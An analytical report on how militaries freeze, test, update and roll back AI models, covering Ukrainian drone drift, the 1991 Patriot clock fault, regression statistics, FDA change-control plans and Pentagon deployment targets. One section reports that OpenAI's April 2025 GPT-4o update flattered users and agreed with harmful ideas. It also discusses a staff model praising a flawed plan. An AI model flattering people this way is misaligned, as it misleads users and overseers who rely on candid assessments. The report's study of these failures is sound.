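Published estimates of how quickly drone warfare changes in Ukraine range from six weeks to four months, partly because they measure different things. A report by the British think tank RUSI, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024), says that a drone system needs new software, behavioural logic, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. Experts quoted by Breaking Defense put the interval at about eight weeks, but they were discussing drones' radio links and jamming. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told Michigan Public (2025) that drone warfare typically evolves every three to four months.

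None of these intervals is a measured lifetime for a recognition model. A radio that the enemy has learned to jam may stop working at once, while a vehicle detector usually gets worse gradually. The closest figure for a model comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. According to CSIS, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone for training, and then updates all the stations remotely. Zvook's stations stay in place and can receive updates over a network, so a week is probably near the fast end of what a force can expect.

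The enemy also adapts its models. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers continuously retrain their models. A force that uses one model version for a year may face several generations of enemy equipment and software in that time.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A frozen version also keeps its known faults until a corrected one arrives. The Patriot air defence system is the standard example, although it ran conventional software with no trained weights.

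GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, explains the fault. The Patriot's computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second, then converted the count to a 24-bit number, which lost a little precision. The error grew by about 0.0034 seconds for every hour the system ran. The computer used this time to calculate the range gate, the area where the radar should next look for an incoming missile. After eight hours the gate had shifted by 55 metres, or 20%. After about 20 hours the shift reached 50%, and the system could no longer track a Scud missile.

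On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours. Its clock had drifted by about 0.34 seconds, which shifted its range gate by 687 metres. As a result, it didn't engage an incoming Scud, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers.

The Army already knew of the fault. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing the shift, and on 16 February it released corrected software. On 21 February it warned users that very long running times could shift the gate, but didn't say how long was too long. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), drawing on Army documents, reported that the tape had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape took two more days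 to reach the base.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20% or less, so a clear instruction to restart that often could have protected the battery while it waited for the software.

The case shows that a frozen version can keep doing harm after engineers have corrected its fault. It is weaker evidence against freezing as a policy, because the Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and officials attributed the delay in delivering the correction to wartime transport, not to approval. A learning model would not have been an obvious remedy either, because the fault was an arithmetic error in the code.

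### How much of the delay comes from approval

Of the 15 days between the Israeli data and the software's arrival at Dhahran, ten went on delivery. Diagnosis, programming and testing shared the other five. A force can divide the delay for an AI model in the same way. Let L be the time from collecting the training data to installing the model, and R the time that each version then stays in service. The data behind the model are on average L + R/2 old while it is in use. If accuracy falls by d percentage points a week, the average loss is

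d × (L + R/2)

Suppose the drone's model loses half a point a week and each version serves for eight weeks. Data collection and training take two weeks, re-assessment four and delivery one, so L is seven weeks and the average loss is 5.5 points. Cutting re-assessment to one week would reduce the loss to 4 points, and instant approval would reduce it to 3.5. Quicker approval would also let the force replace the model more often, shortening R. But the fixed weights would still cause some loss, because data collection, training and delivery would take three weeks and the drone couldn't adapt during a flight.

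The half-point figure is invented, and real drift can come in jumps, but the formula is still useful for finding the longest delay. For American programmes, the longest delay may well be approval, since a security authorisation that took 12 months would outlast six of the eight-week cycles reported from Ukraine.

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) describes a British fast lane, open since April 2026, that is meant to buy software and AI in three months. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken 6.5 years on average to award. The fast lane shortens the wait for a contract but does not speed up the re-assessment of a changed model. CSIS also warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use.

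Better access to data shortens another part of the delay. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies were training models on combat data that the government had gathered in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Janes (2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement in August for access to a similar Ukrainian database. British testers would still have to check a model trained on that data in all the places where British units might use the model.

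When a force knows of a fault, it can also save time by testing the correction less. Suppose its drones meet N vehicles a day and the fault adds Δ to the failure rate. Waiting D days for tests causes N × Δ × D extra failures. If the untested correction has a probability r of adding h to the failure rate, and nobody notices for D′ days, skipping the tests causes N × r × h × D′ extra failures on average. With 1,000 vehicles a day, a fault that adds 2 percentage points and a five-day test, waiting causes 100 extra failures. If one correction in ten is bad, and a bad one adds 20 percentage points for ten days, skipping the test causes 200 on average. If only one in 50 is bad, the average falls to 40, and the force should install the correction at once. A force can estimate r from the share of its past updates that failed re-assessment.

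### Several versions, local knowledge and newer models

A force can rarely update its whole fleet in a day. Each Patriot battery had to shut down for at least one to two hours to load a new version, so updating every battery at once would have left a gap in the defence. During a changeover, units need instructions, spare copies and valid approvals for both versions, and any fault the versions share has to be fixed twice.

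A force may also choose to use more models. Ukraine's defence ministry found that small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single large one. Ukraine also approved 140 drone designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024. A force with separate summer, winter and mud-season models for 12 types of drone would have 36 models to assess, which would take 10,800 trials at 300 per model. But it could test the winter model before the snow came and switch to it when the snow arrived, with no learning in service.

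Frozen models also can't use what a unit learns about its own area. If a drone's model mistakes a burnt-out tractor for a tank, and the drone passes it ten times a day, the crew will get about 300 false reports a month. The crew soon learns to ignore them, but its replacements have to learn this again. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting robots store successful field experience raised their success on varied tasks from 74.0% to 87.9%. The figure comes from the system's own developer and concerns physical skills, not target recognition, but it suggests that local knowledge can help considerably. A crew can get part of this benefit while the model stays frozen by marking the wreck on a map that hides reports from that spot. The map then becomes part of the configuration, and it needs an expiry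 date in case a real tank parks there.

The main disadvantage of freezing the headquarters language model may be that it falls behind newer models. When a supplier releases a better model, staff go without the improvement, though their summaries get no worse, and an opponent may have it. How much they lose depends on the work. A new model that is better at mathematics may add nothing to summaries of patrol reports, so the headquarters should run both versions on its own documents before deciding how much it loses by waiting. An old model may also become expensive to keep once its supplier stops supporting the software around it.

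### Detecting drift without the true answers

The operator of a reconnaissance drone seldom learns what was under the trees, so it is hard to check whether the model was right. JSP 936 requires projects to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS points out that nobody has turned this into concrete contract terms. Each programme has to choose its own monitoring methods, and each method detects only some kinds of drift.

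The model's confidence is the easiest signal to monitor but one of the least reliable. In the Air Force test, a monitor that relied on it would have reported 90% accuracy when the real figure was 25%. The National Academies explain that models can't robustly recognise inputs unlike their training data. A sudden fall in confidence is worth investigating, but steady confidence doesn't show that the model is still accurate.

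A programme can instead compare the conditions in service with those in the tests. If the accuracy in each condition hasn't changed, the fall in overall accuracy is at most

TV × (best accuracy − worst accuracy)

where TV is the total variation between the old mix of conditions and the new one. In the snow example, the share of vehicles on snow rose from 5% to 60%, so TV is 0.55. The best and worst accuracies differ by 35 points, and the fall can't exceed about 19, which is what happened. This method needs no true answers in the field, but it needs test results for each condition, and it won't reveal that the enemy has repainted its trucks.

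Analysts can find some of those changes by labelling a random sample of frames. The sample must include frames in which the model reported nothing, or the analysts will never see a miss. They make mistakes too, but a programme can allow for this. If the model is wrong on a yes-or-no question at rate a, the analysts are wrong at rate b, and their errors are independent, they will disagree at the rate

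D = a + b − 2ab, so a = (D − b) / (1 − 2b)

If analysts are wrong 16% of the time, a disagreement rate of 43% implies that the model is wrong about 40% of the time. If disagreement rises to 60%, the model is wrong about 65% of the time. The main weakness of these estimates is that they assume the analysts and the model make errors independently. A good decoy fools both, and they then agree on the wrong answer. Snow may also raise the analysts' error rate, b, so the programme should measure it again each season with images whose contents it knows.

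The crew can also create test cases with known answers by flying over one of its own trucks. Suppose the model normally misses the truck on 1% of passes, and a dirty lens raises this to 10%. A crew that makes 20 passes a day and raises an alarm at two or more misses in a day has about a 61% chance of detecting the problem on the first day and an 85% chance of detecting it by the end of the second. With a clean lens, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.7% a day. This is a good test of the camera and the software, but a poor guide to how well the model detects enemy vehicles under nets.

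For the language model, an officer can write 50 questions each week about that week's reports, answer them by hand, and compare the model's answers with their own. Errors caused by new unit names and abbreviations will show up in this test before they affect a plan.

All these methods depend on recorded data. In 1991, American commanders declined to attach recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli units used them, and the recordings revealed the clock fault. The monitor also needs testing. The National Academies recommend that testers use a simulated attack to make the model fail and check that the monitor detects the failure.

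Some errors that look like drift come from outdated information outside the model. On 28 February 2026 an American missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reported that, according to sources briefed on preliminary findings, the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Former officials blamed people, not AI, though the Pentagon had given no official explanation at the time. If their account is right, no test of a recognition model would have revealed the danger, so a programme has to check the age of its target data separately.

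### When to restrict or withdraw a model

Restricting the model's use works when a crew can recognise the conditions in which it fails. If accuracy has collapsed only over snow, the unit can switch off the model's reports there and keep using them elsewhere. Matviyuk makes a similar distinction by type of operation. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where targets aren't camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

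A force can also limit a model to tasks in which people can tell whether its output is plausible. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey describes such narrow uses as a kind of safety net. This safeguard fails when the operator has no knowledge that the model lacks. For example, a crew can more easily reject a false report of a tank in a lake than one of a tank in a wood.

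If nobody can say when the model fails, restricting its use by terrain or weather won't help, and the force has to decide whether the model is still better than nothing. For the reconnaissance crew, that depends partly on time. Suppose checking a report takes two minutes, and finding a vehicle without the model takes ten. If a share π of the reports is correct, the crew spends an average of 2/π minutes checking reports for each real vehicle, so the model saves time as long as π is above 20%. The crew must also keep searching for vehicles the model misses, which raises this threshold. A unit that fires on the reports needs a far higher threshold, set by the harm a false report could do.

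Commanders should set these limits before deployment and name the person who can suspend the model, because during an operation there will nearly always be a reason to wait for more evidence. Withdrawing the model is realistic only if the crew can still do the job without it. If the drone's operators have accepted the model's reports for a year without searching the frames themselves, they will search slowly once it is withdrawn, so units need to practise with the model switched off.

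## Replacing a frozen model with a newly assessed one

To replace a frozen model, developers train a new version away from the fielded system, and testers compare it with the old one. The new version then runs beside the old one without authority to act. If officials approve it, a few units receive it first, and every unit keeps the old version in case the new one fails. Collecting test data and agreeing on pass marks can take longer than the tests themselves, so a force that does this work in advance can replace models much faster.

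### From the trigger to a new version

The process starts when someone decides that the model needs replacing, for instance because monitoring has found drift or a supplier is ending support. The programme should then write down what the new version must do better, what it must still do as well as before, and which results would make the programme reject it. If developers set these criteria after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose ones that the new version meets.

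Suppose crews report that the reconnaissance drone's model misses trucks under white camouflage nets. Analysts label the trucks in the drones' recordings, and developers train a new version on these images together with the old training data, so that the network is less likely to forget what it learned before. For each image, the programme records its origin, who labelled it and which versions of the model were trained on it. An enemy may have staged some of the scenes, so if analysts later learn that a row of trucks was inflatable, developers can use these records to find every version trained on those images.

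Outside companies often need access to such recordings. CSIS describes a Ukrainian arrangement in which military authorities select the relevant data and let companies train models on it inside a protected military environment. The arrangement also makes it easier to know which data went into a model.

Testers must set their test images aside before training begins, and should divide the recordings by flight instead of by frame. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds over one truck produces 300 nearly identical images. If some go into training and others into the test, the new model can score well just by memorising that truck.

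### Comparing two versions on 2,000 images

The regression test runs both versions on the same images. Suppose the old model gets 1,900 of 2,000 right and the new one gets 1,920 right. The totals suggest that the new model fixed 20 errors, but it actually fixed 50 and made 30 new ones:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,870 | 30 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 |

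McNemar's test asks whether a difference like this could be luck. It ignores the 1,920 images on which both versions are right or both are wrong, because these can't show which version is better. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of the other 80 images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 80 tosses of a fair coin. With b for the errors fixed and c for the new errors, the test computes

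χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 80 ≈ 4.5

The 1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A value of 4.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, so equally accurate versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of images would give a p-value of about 0.13, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the evidence of a difference was too weak.

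The calculation assumes that the images are independent. If the 2,000 images show only 200 vehicles, ten times each, the 50 fixes might come from five vehicles and the 30 new errors from three. A split of five to three has a p-value of about 0.73, so it is no evidence of improvement.

Even a sound result only shows that the new model is more accurate on average. Testers still have to look at the 30 new errors one by one, because they may be worse than the 50 the new model fixed. Suppose 14 are distant trucks the model now misses, nine are cars it labels as trucks, and seven are ambulances it labels as military trucks. If the force considers an ambulance error 20 times as bad as any other, the new errors have a total weight of 23 + 7 × 20 = 163, against 50 for the errors fixed, so by that measure the update does more harm than good.

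The seven ambulances could be a coincidence. If the new model fixed no ambulance errors, then all seven changes went the same way, which would happen by chance, in one direction or the other, about 1.6% of the time. But testers who examine 20 types of vehicle will sometimes find a result like that by luck. They should collect more ambulance images and test both versions again. If the new model makes no new errors on 300 of them, then by the rule of three its rate of new errors on ambulances is below about 1%.

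A regression set should also include every image that revealed a serious fault in an earlier version. There may be only a few dozen of these, too few to affect the average, so the programme should require the new version to pass all of them.

### New images and a trial without authority

Developers adjust the model in response to regression test results, so over time they partly fit it to the tests. Suppose they try 20 new versions, none of which is better than the old one. If each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. A separate team should therefore test the final candidate on images that the developers have never seen, including recent ones from the places where units will use the drone. Once developers have studied those images, the team needs new ones for the next update.

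The new model can then run beside the old one in service. The crew sees only the old model's reports, while a recorder stores the new model's reports for later comparison. If the drone's processor can't run both, engineers can run the new model on the recorded frames after landing. Analysts can save time by concentrating on the cases where the two models' reports differ. If drones film 10,000 vehicles and the reports differ on 4% of them, the analysts have 400 cases to examine. They should also check a random sample of the rest, since both models may misidentify the same decoy.

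This kind of trial can't show how crews will react to the new reports. The old model's reports also influence where the crew points the camera, so the recordings may lack close-ups that the crew would have taken in response to the new model's reports.

For the headquarters language model, the server can send a copy of each question to the new version and hide its answers from staff. An officer then compares pairs of answers without knowing which version wrote which. During the trial, the new version must not have access to any tool that sends messages or changes files, because it could then act without approval.

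### Approval, release and rollback

The official who approves the new version should see the list of new errors as well as the overall score. They can reject the version, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a second check of any truck reported near a hospital. If it is approved, the authority signs a new manifest, and the first units install the new model.

Releasing an update unit by unit is better than scattering it across the fleet, because the operators in each unit then have to learn how only one version behaves. Suppose the new version has an undiscovered fault that affects one vehicle in 1,000. If the first unit has ten drones and each films 50 vehicles a day, they will film 3,000 vehicles in six days, and the fault has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Someone also has to notice it, so the first unit should have crews with time to check the reports.

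Rollback depends on preparation. Each drone can carry the old 50 MB model as a named fallback, and crews should practise switching to it. They must restore the entire old configuration, including the reporting threshold, along with the weights. The force should write down in advance which results will lead to a rollback and who can order one.

Language models can be harder to roll back because users build on them. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT includes custom GPTs, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A custom GPT is a chatbot that a user has given instructions for a particular task. Replacing the model changes the behaviour of every custom GPT built on it, and instructions that staff have rewritten for the new model may work badly with the old one. The force should therefore test a sample of custom GPTs before each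 update and save their instructions along with the model version.

The old model may have become unsafe, perhaps because the enemy has learned how to fool it. In that case, restricting the new model to conditions where it works may be better than going back to the old one.

### How much to test

The number of weights that changed is a poor guide to how much testing an update needs, since fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The share of outputs that changed is a better guide, together with what the change was for. For the drone, a programme might set these minimum requirements:

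| Change | Re-assessment before release |
|---|---|
| Same weights, new compiler | Compare all outputs on 3,000 recorded vehicles; one check flight |
| Retraining on known vehicle types in tested conditions | Regression test, test on new images, trial beside the old model |
| Retraining for a new condition, such as snow | The same, plus test flights in snow |
| A new type of vehicle | The same as for known types, plus tests for confusion with every similar type and training for operators |
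| A new network design or supplier | The full assessment |

An armed drone may also need legal review and senior approval, particularly for a new type of target.

The amount of testing depends on the harm an error could do as well as on the change. If crews use the drone to count trucks, the force may accept a 1% rate of mislabelled civilian vehicles. If another unit uses the drone's reports to decide where to fire, the force might require 0.1%, which takes ten times as many error-free trials to show. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that software for personnel matters needs very different tests from a weapon, and he worries that treating all AI alike will slow the Pentagon down.

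### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A company that sells software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol would specify the data, the training method and the accuracy that the new version must reach. If the new version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan.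 A change outside the plan, such as detecting another disease, would generally need its own review.

A plan for the drone could allow an update if:

- developers add images only of vehicle types that the model already reports
- the network design, number format, threshold and camera stay the same
- accuracy doesn't fall on 2,000 images that developers have never seen, with no new errors on 300 ambulances
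- the programme has released no other update that month
- officials approved the plan within the last six months

Officials would then approve the limits once, and testers would only have to confirm that each update met them. The limits also have to stop small losses from adding up. If a plan let accuracy fall by half a point with each monthly release, every version could pass and the model could still be six points less accurate after a year. Testers should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the model officials originally approved.

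Plans for weapons would have to be stricter than the FDA's because an enemy who learns which images a force uses for testing can design disguises that the images don't cover. The force would have to keep its test images secret, renew them often and suspend the plan when the enemy changes tactics. It also can't rely on monitoring after release as much as a hospital can, because hospitals can often confirm a diagnosis later, but a force may never learn what its drone missed.

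The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer. In a military programme, the organisation that wants the update may also approve it, so the plan should name a separate test team with the power to stop a release. The plan should exclude new targets, new kinds of terrain and looser rules for attacking, because these changes could undermine the findings on which lawyers based their review.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

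On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that the new version flattered them and agreed with them too readily, even when they expressed harmful ideas. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

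In early May, OpenAI published an account of its mistakes. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measured results were good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. The developers had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this signal had weakened another that had limited flattery.

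A similar fault could do serious harm in a headquarters. If an officer asks the model to find weaknesses in a plan and it praises the plan instead, the officer may prefer the new version to the old one. Testers can check for this by submitting the same flawed plan twice, once as the officer's own work and once as a rival's, and comparing how many flaws the model finds. But they can only write such a test if they have already thought of the fault, so the doubts of experienced testers should be enough to delay a release.

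The rollback was quick because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. If a drone received a bad update just before losing radio contact, it would keep the bad version until it landed.

### What shortened the cycle

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that in autumn 2023 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, demonstrated that they could cut the time for an update from six months to a few days, a 97% reduction. During the demonstration, the team collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and sent them back to operators, according to a Navy officer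 quoted in a DIU announcement that ExecutiveBiz reported.

A 97% reduction means updates became about 33 times as fast. The project's suppliers give different figures. Latent AI's *AI Under Fire* repeats the 97%, but a case study by the same company gives an 18-fold reduction, which would cut six months to about ten days. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* says that retraining fell from 12 months to six days (about 61-fold) and deployment from six months to six days (about 30-fold). The companies may be measuring different parts of the work. The DIU's figure is the best one to use because it comes from the government, although the DIU helped run the project and had reason to present it well.

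Most of the gain seems to have come from shared tools. Verdict (2024) reports that five companies supplied parts of a system for tracking, changing and redeploying models, which left the Navy's developers free to work on the models themselves. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand its role. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. This is a supplier's claim about a hypothetical case, and the Navy had not commented on it.

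Faster updates have had a smaller effect on the mine-hunting itself. A DIU official told gCaptain that the project had helped halve the time needed to search the sea floor. The announcements don't give the updated models' error rates or how much of those few days went on testing, so they aren't evidence that a force can assess a new model properly in a week.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots, shortened the cycle differently. Changing an aircraft's control system normally takes years. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development* reports that it takes a few months on this aircraft, after which engineers can make changes overnight based on that day's flight. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year.

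An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes this speed largely to the aircraft's safety trip system, which lets the team fly updated AI pilots within hours. A human pilot on board can also take over. These safeguards make an error in the new version less likely to cause a crash, so the team can accept more uncertainty before each flight.

Real flights revealed problems that simulations had missed. Wallin says many of the new behaviours that excited developers in simulation led test pilots to switch off the AI and end the test. This is a good reason to start flight tests early, but a poor reason to send updates to the front at the same pace. An attack drone has no pilot on board to take over, and a safety system that prevents crashes won't prevent an attack on the wrong vehicle.

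### The 30-day target

In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In his memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers and argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Leaders must remove obstacles in areas that include testing and certification, and a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive requirements not set by statute. Such waivers could affect much of the testing that only department manuals require, though federal law requires operational tests for major weapons programmes.

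The memorandum also requires monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, as well as measures of usage and effect on missions, but it does not require a count of the errors that new versions introduce. An official who has to report speed every month, but not new errors, has a reason to approve an update early.

ChatGPT took much longer than 30 days to reach GenAI.mil. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported that the launch was a few weeks away, and *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July* (Edwards, 2026) quoted an OpenAI official describing it as "extremely soon". The Pentagon launched ChatGPT on the platform on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*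 (Tucker, 2026) attributes the wait to "months of security testing". According to Military Times, a former official said that such testing involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency.

The Pentagon's 30-day target runs from a model's public release, not from an agreement with its supplier, so the 203 days don't strictly show that it missed the target. ChatGPT was also new to the platform, and later versions may need less security work. The headquarters would still have to test the accuracy of the model's summaries, which security testing doesn't cover.

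A 30-day schedule is possible for a low-risk office tool if the supplier is already on the platform and the tests are ready. For example:

1. Install the new version and check its files (2 days).
2. Run the regression tests (3 days).
3. Test it on new documents and check for refusals (10 days).
4. Run it beside the old version (10 days).
5. Review the results and approve it (5 days).

This leaves no time to fix any faults the tests reveal. A firm deadline would therefore pressure officials to approve a version with known faults, while a target they could miss without penalty would encourage them to prepare the tests early.

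### Training on classified data

The Pentagon is also discussing whether companies could train special versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Language models on classified networks can already read such material to answer a question, but training would put information from it into the weights. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that the Pentagon would combine a copy of a model with the data in an accredited data centre and keep ownership of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with security clearance.

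A version trained this way might understand military reports much better. But it would be a different model from the one the company sells, so the company's test results would no longer be enough to approve it. Each time the company released a new model, the force would have to repeat the classified training and then the assessment. If the two steps took 60 days in total, the classified version could not meet a 30-day target.

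The Pentagon plans to try the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. This is a sensible way to find faults in the process before putting secrets at risk, but it can't show how well a model will handle classified reports. Testers will need classified test documents that they keep out of training, and they should include questions designed to extract secrets. A model trained on data from several intelligence programmes might reveal details of one to a user who has clearance only for another. Hiding the original documents from that user doesn't prevent this once the information is in the weights. The force may therefore need a separate version for each group of users, each with its own assessment.

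### How the Pentagon tested Claude's replacements

After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to replace Claude in systems that people were already using. Michael, the official in charge of the move, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had been transferred and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of that month, but the later account by Toh and Mullins suggests the rest took longer.

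The Pentagon has published little about how it tested the replacements. Michael told reporters that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Users' approval matters because a tool that people dislike may go unused, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and in the GPT-4o case it was one of the signals that misled the developers. The Pentagon may have done more rigorous tests in secret, but nothing public shows how many errors the new models fixed or how many they introduced.

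A better test would give Claude and each replacement the same past tasks, then count the errors the replacement fixes and the new ones it makes, as in the comparison of 2,000 images. The force must collect Claude's answers before it loses access, because without them it would have nothing to compare the replacements with. The same applies to any forced change of supplier, including one caused by a bankruptcy.

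Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A second assessed model from another supplier would be a useful fallback, particularly if the first supplier withdraws. But eight companies have agreements for classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and if each releases four new models a year, testers will face 32 re-assessments a year for each kind of task. The force could reduce this number by choosing only two models for each task.

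### The case for speed and the case for caution

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an audience at CNAS that AI updates may have to happen within hours or days. He said that a model left unchanged in a war will become outdated, the enemy will corrupt it, and "it'll be worse than not having AI in the first place". He doubts that every update can go back to a central test facility during a war, and suggests that units could have their own qualified AI testers.

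Testing by the unit itself could work for small changes. A central team could supply sealed test images and fixed pass marks, and the unit's tester could run the new model on those images, and on recent ones from the unit's own area, in an afternoon. The tester should report to someone other than the commander who is waiting for the update. A unit could not do the same for a new type of target, because it would rarely have enough examples to find uncommon errors.

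The Pentagon says speed has also brought benefits in staff work. In May it told Congress that nine writers in an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. But the claim is about access to an AI tool, and doesn't show that a newer model would have done much better than a slightly older one.

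Shanahan also warned that if the United States fields systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, it will discover on the battlefield that some of them don't work as intended. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS similarly warn, in a passage that Latent AI quotes, that a force with poorly validated AI may simply make "bad decisions faster".

The case for speed is strongest when a model is already failing and people's lives depend on it, as with a drone that can't recognise a new type of mine or a vehicle detector that the enemy has learned to fool. The case is weaker for a headquarters language model that still writes adequate summaries, since waiting another month for a better one usually does little harm. The Pentagon's tightest deadline, its 30-day target, applies to commercial models like this one, so it covers some of the updates that could most safely wait.

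## Letting a system learn in service within limits

A force that lets weights change in service can no longer argue that the model in use is the one testers assessed. Instead, it needs either an assessment that covers every model the learning procedure could produce, or something outside the model that keeps the system safe whatever the model has learned.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, state the condition on the learning procedure exactly. Let w be the assessed weights, M(w, D) the change that the procedure makes after meeting data D, and φ a measure of harm, such as the error rate. The procedure is safe at level δ if

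for every D, the average of φ(w + M(w, D)) ≤ δ

with the average taken over the conditions of the original assessment. "Every D" includes data that an enemy has chosen. A procedure that never changes anything meets the condition as long as the assessed model does, so a full freeze is the simplest case. The condition doesn't require the model to learn anything useful.

Lesort sorts ordinary methods of continual learning into four families: adding neurons for new tasks, holding important weights nearly fixed, replaying stored examples, and training a second network to generate imitations of old examples. These methods can reduce catastrophic forgetting, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that they have no formal guarantees. The designs below add limits, starting with the one that allows the least change.

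### A frozen model with a writable store

A system can keep its weights fixed and still learn by adding entries to a store. Suppose the drone's network turns each vehicle image into a list of numbers, and the software gives the vehicle the label of the nearest stored example. To teach the drone to recognise a new type of truck, the crew adds a few labelled images, and it can delete them to reverse the change.

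A new entry can still change old answers. If the stored example nearest to an image is a truck 2 units away, the drone calls the image a truck, but adding a tractor example 1 unit away changes the answer to tractor. Designers can limit this by giving each entry a radius beyond which it has no effect. Suppose the software rejects any entry that would affect more than 0.1% of a representative set of recorded vehicles, and the store holds at most 20 new entries. Learning can then change at most about 2% of the drone's answers, so its failure rate can rise by at most about two percentage points. An authority can assess this limit before the drone has learned anything. The limit fails if the enemy arranges for most of its vehicles to fall within the radius of a bad entry.

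Singh and colleagues built a system of this kind for robots. It stores skills as "capsules", each of which pairs a recorded movement with the situation it suits. When a robot meets a slightly unfamiliar situation, such as having to lift a heavier shield, it adapts the closest stored movement. If its sensors confirm that the movement worked, it saves the adapted version as a new capsule without asking an operator. The software merges similar capsules and deletes unused ones to stay within a fixed memory limit.

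They tested it on a robot arm, a robot dog, a humanoid, a quadcopter and an off-road vehicle. The rise from 74.0% to 87.9% mentioned earlier was for single skills. On whole tasks, average success across the five robots rose only from 65.8% to 68.0%. The baselines were standard robot-control models that had trained on the same data and then faced the same new situations. One, π₀, fell from 56.1% to 50.5% after further training.

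Accuracy on ten longer missions rose from 70.3% to 80.5%, but these figures are hard to interpret without the scoring and retry rules, which the paper lists as unreported. If a mission needs four skills and each works 74% of the time independently, only 30% of missions should succeed, so the trials may have allowed retries or partial credit.

The missions included sweeping for explosives and cutting the wires of a bomb, but these trials were not run in military conditions. The saving process has yet to be measured in the field, and nobody has measured how often a robot saves a movement that only seemed to succeed. An approving official would need that rate most, because a robot can go on reusing a bad capsule.

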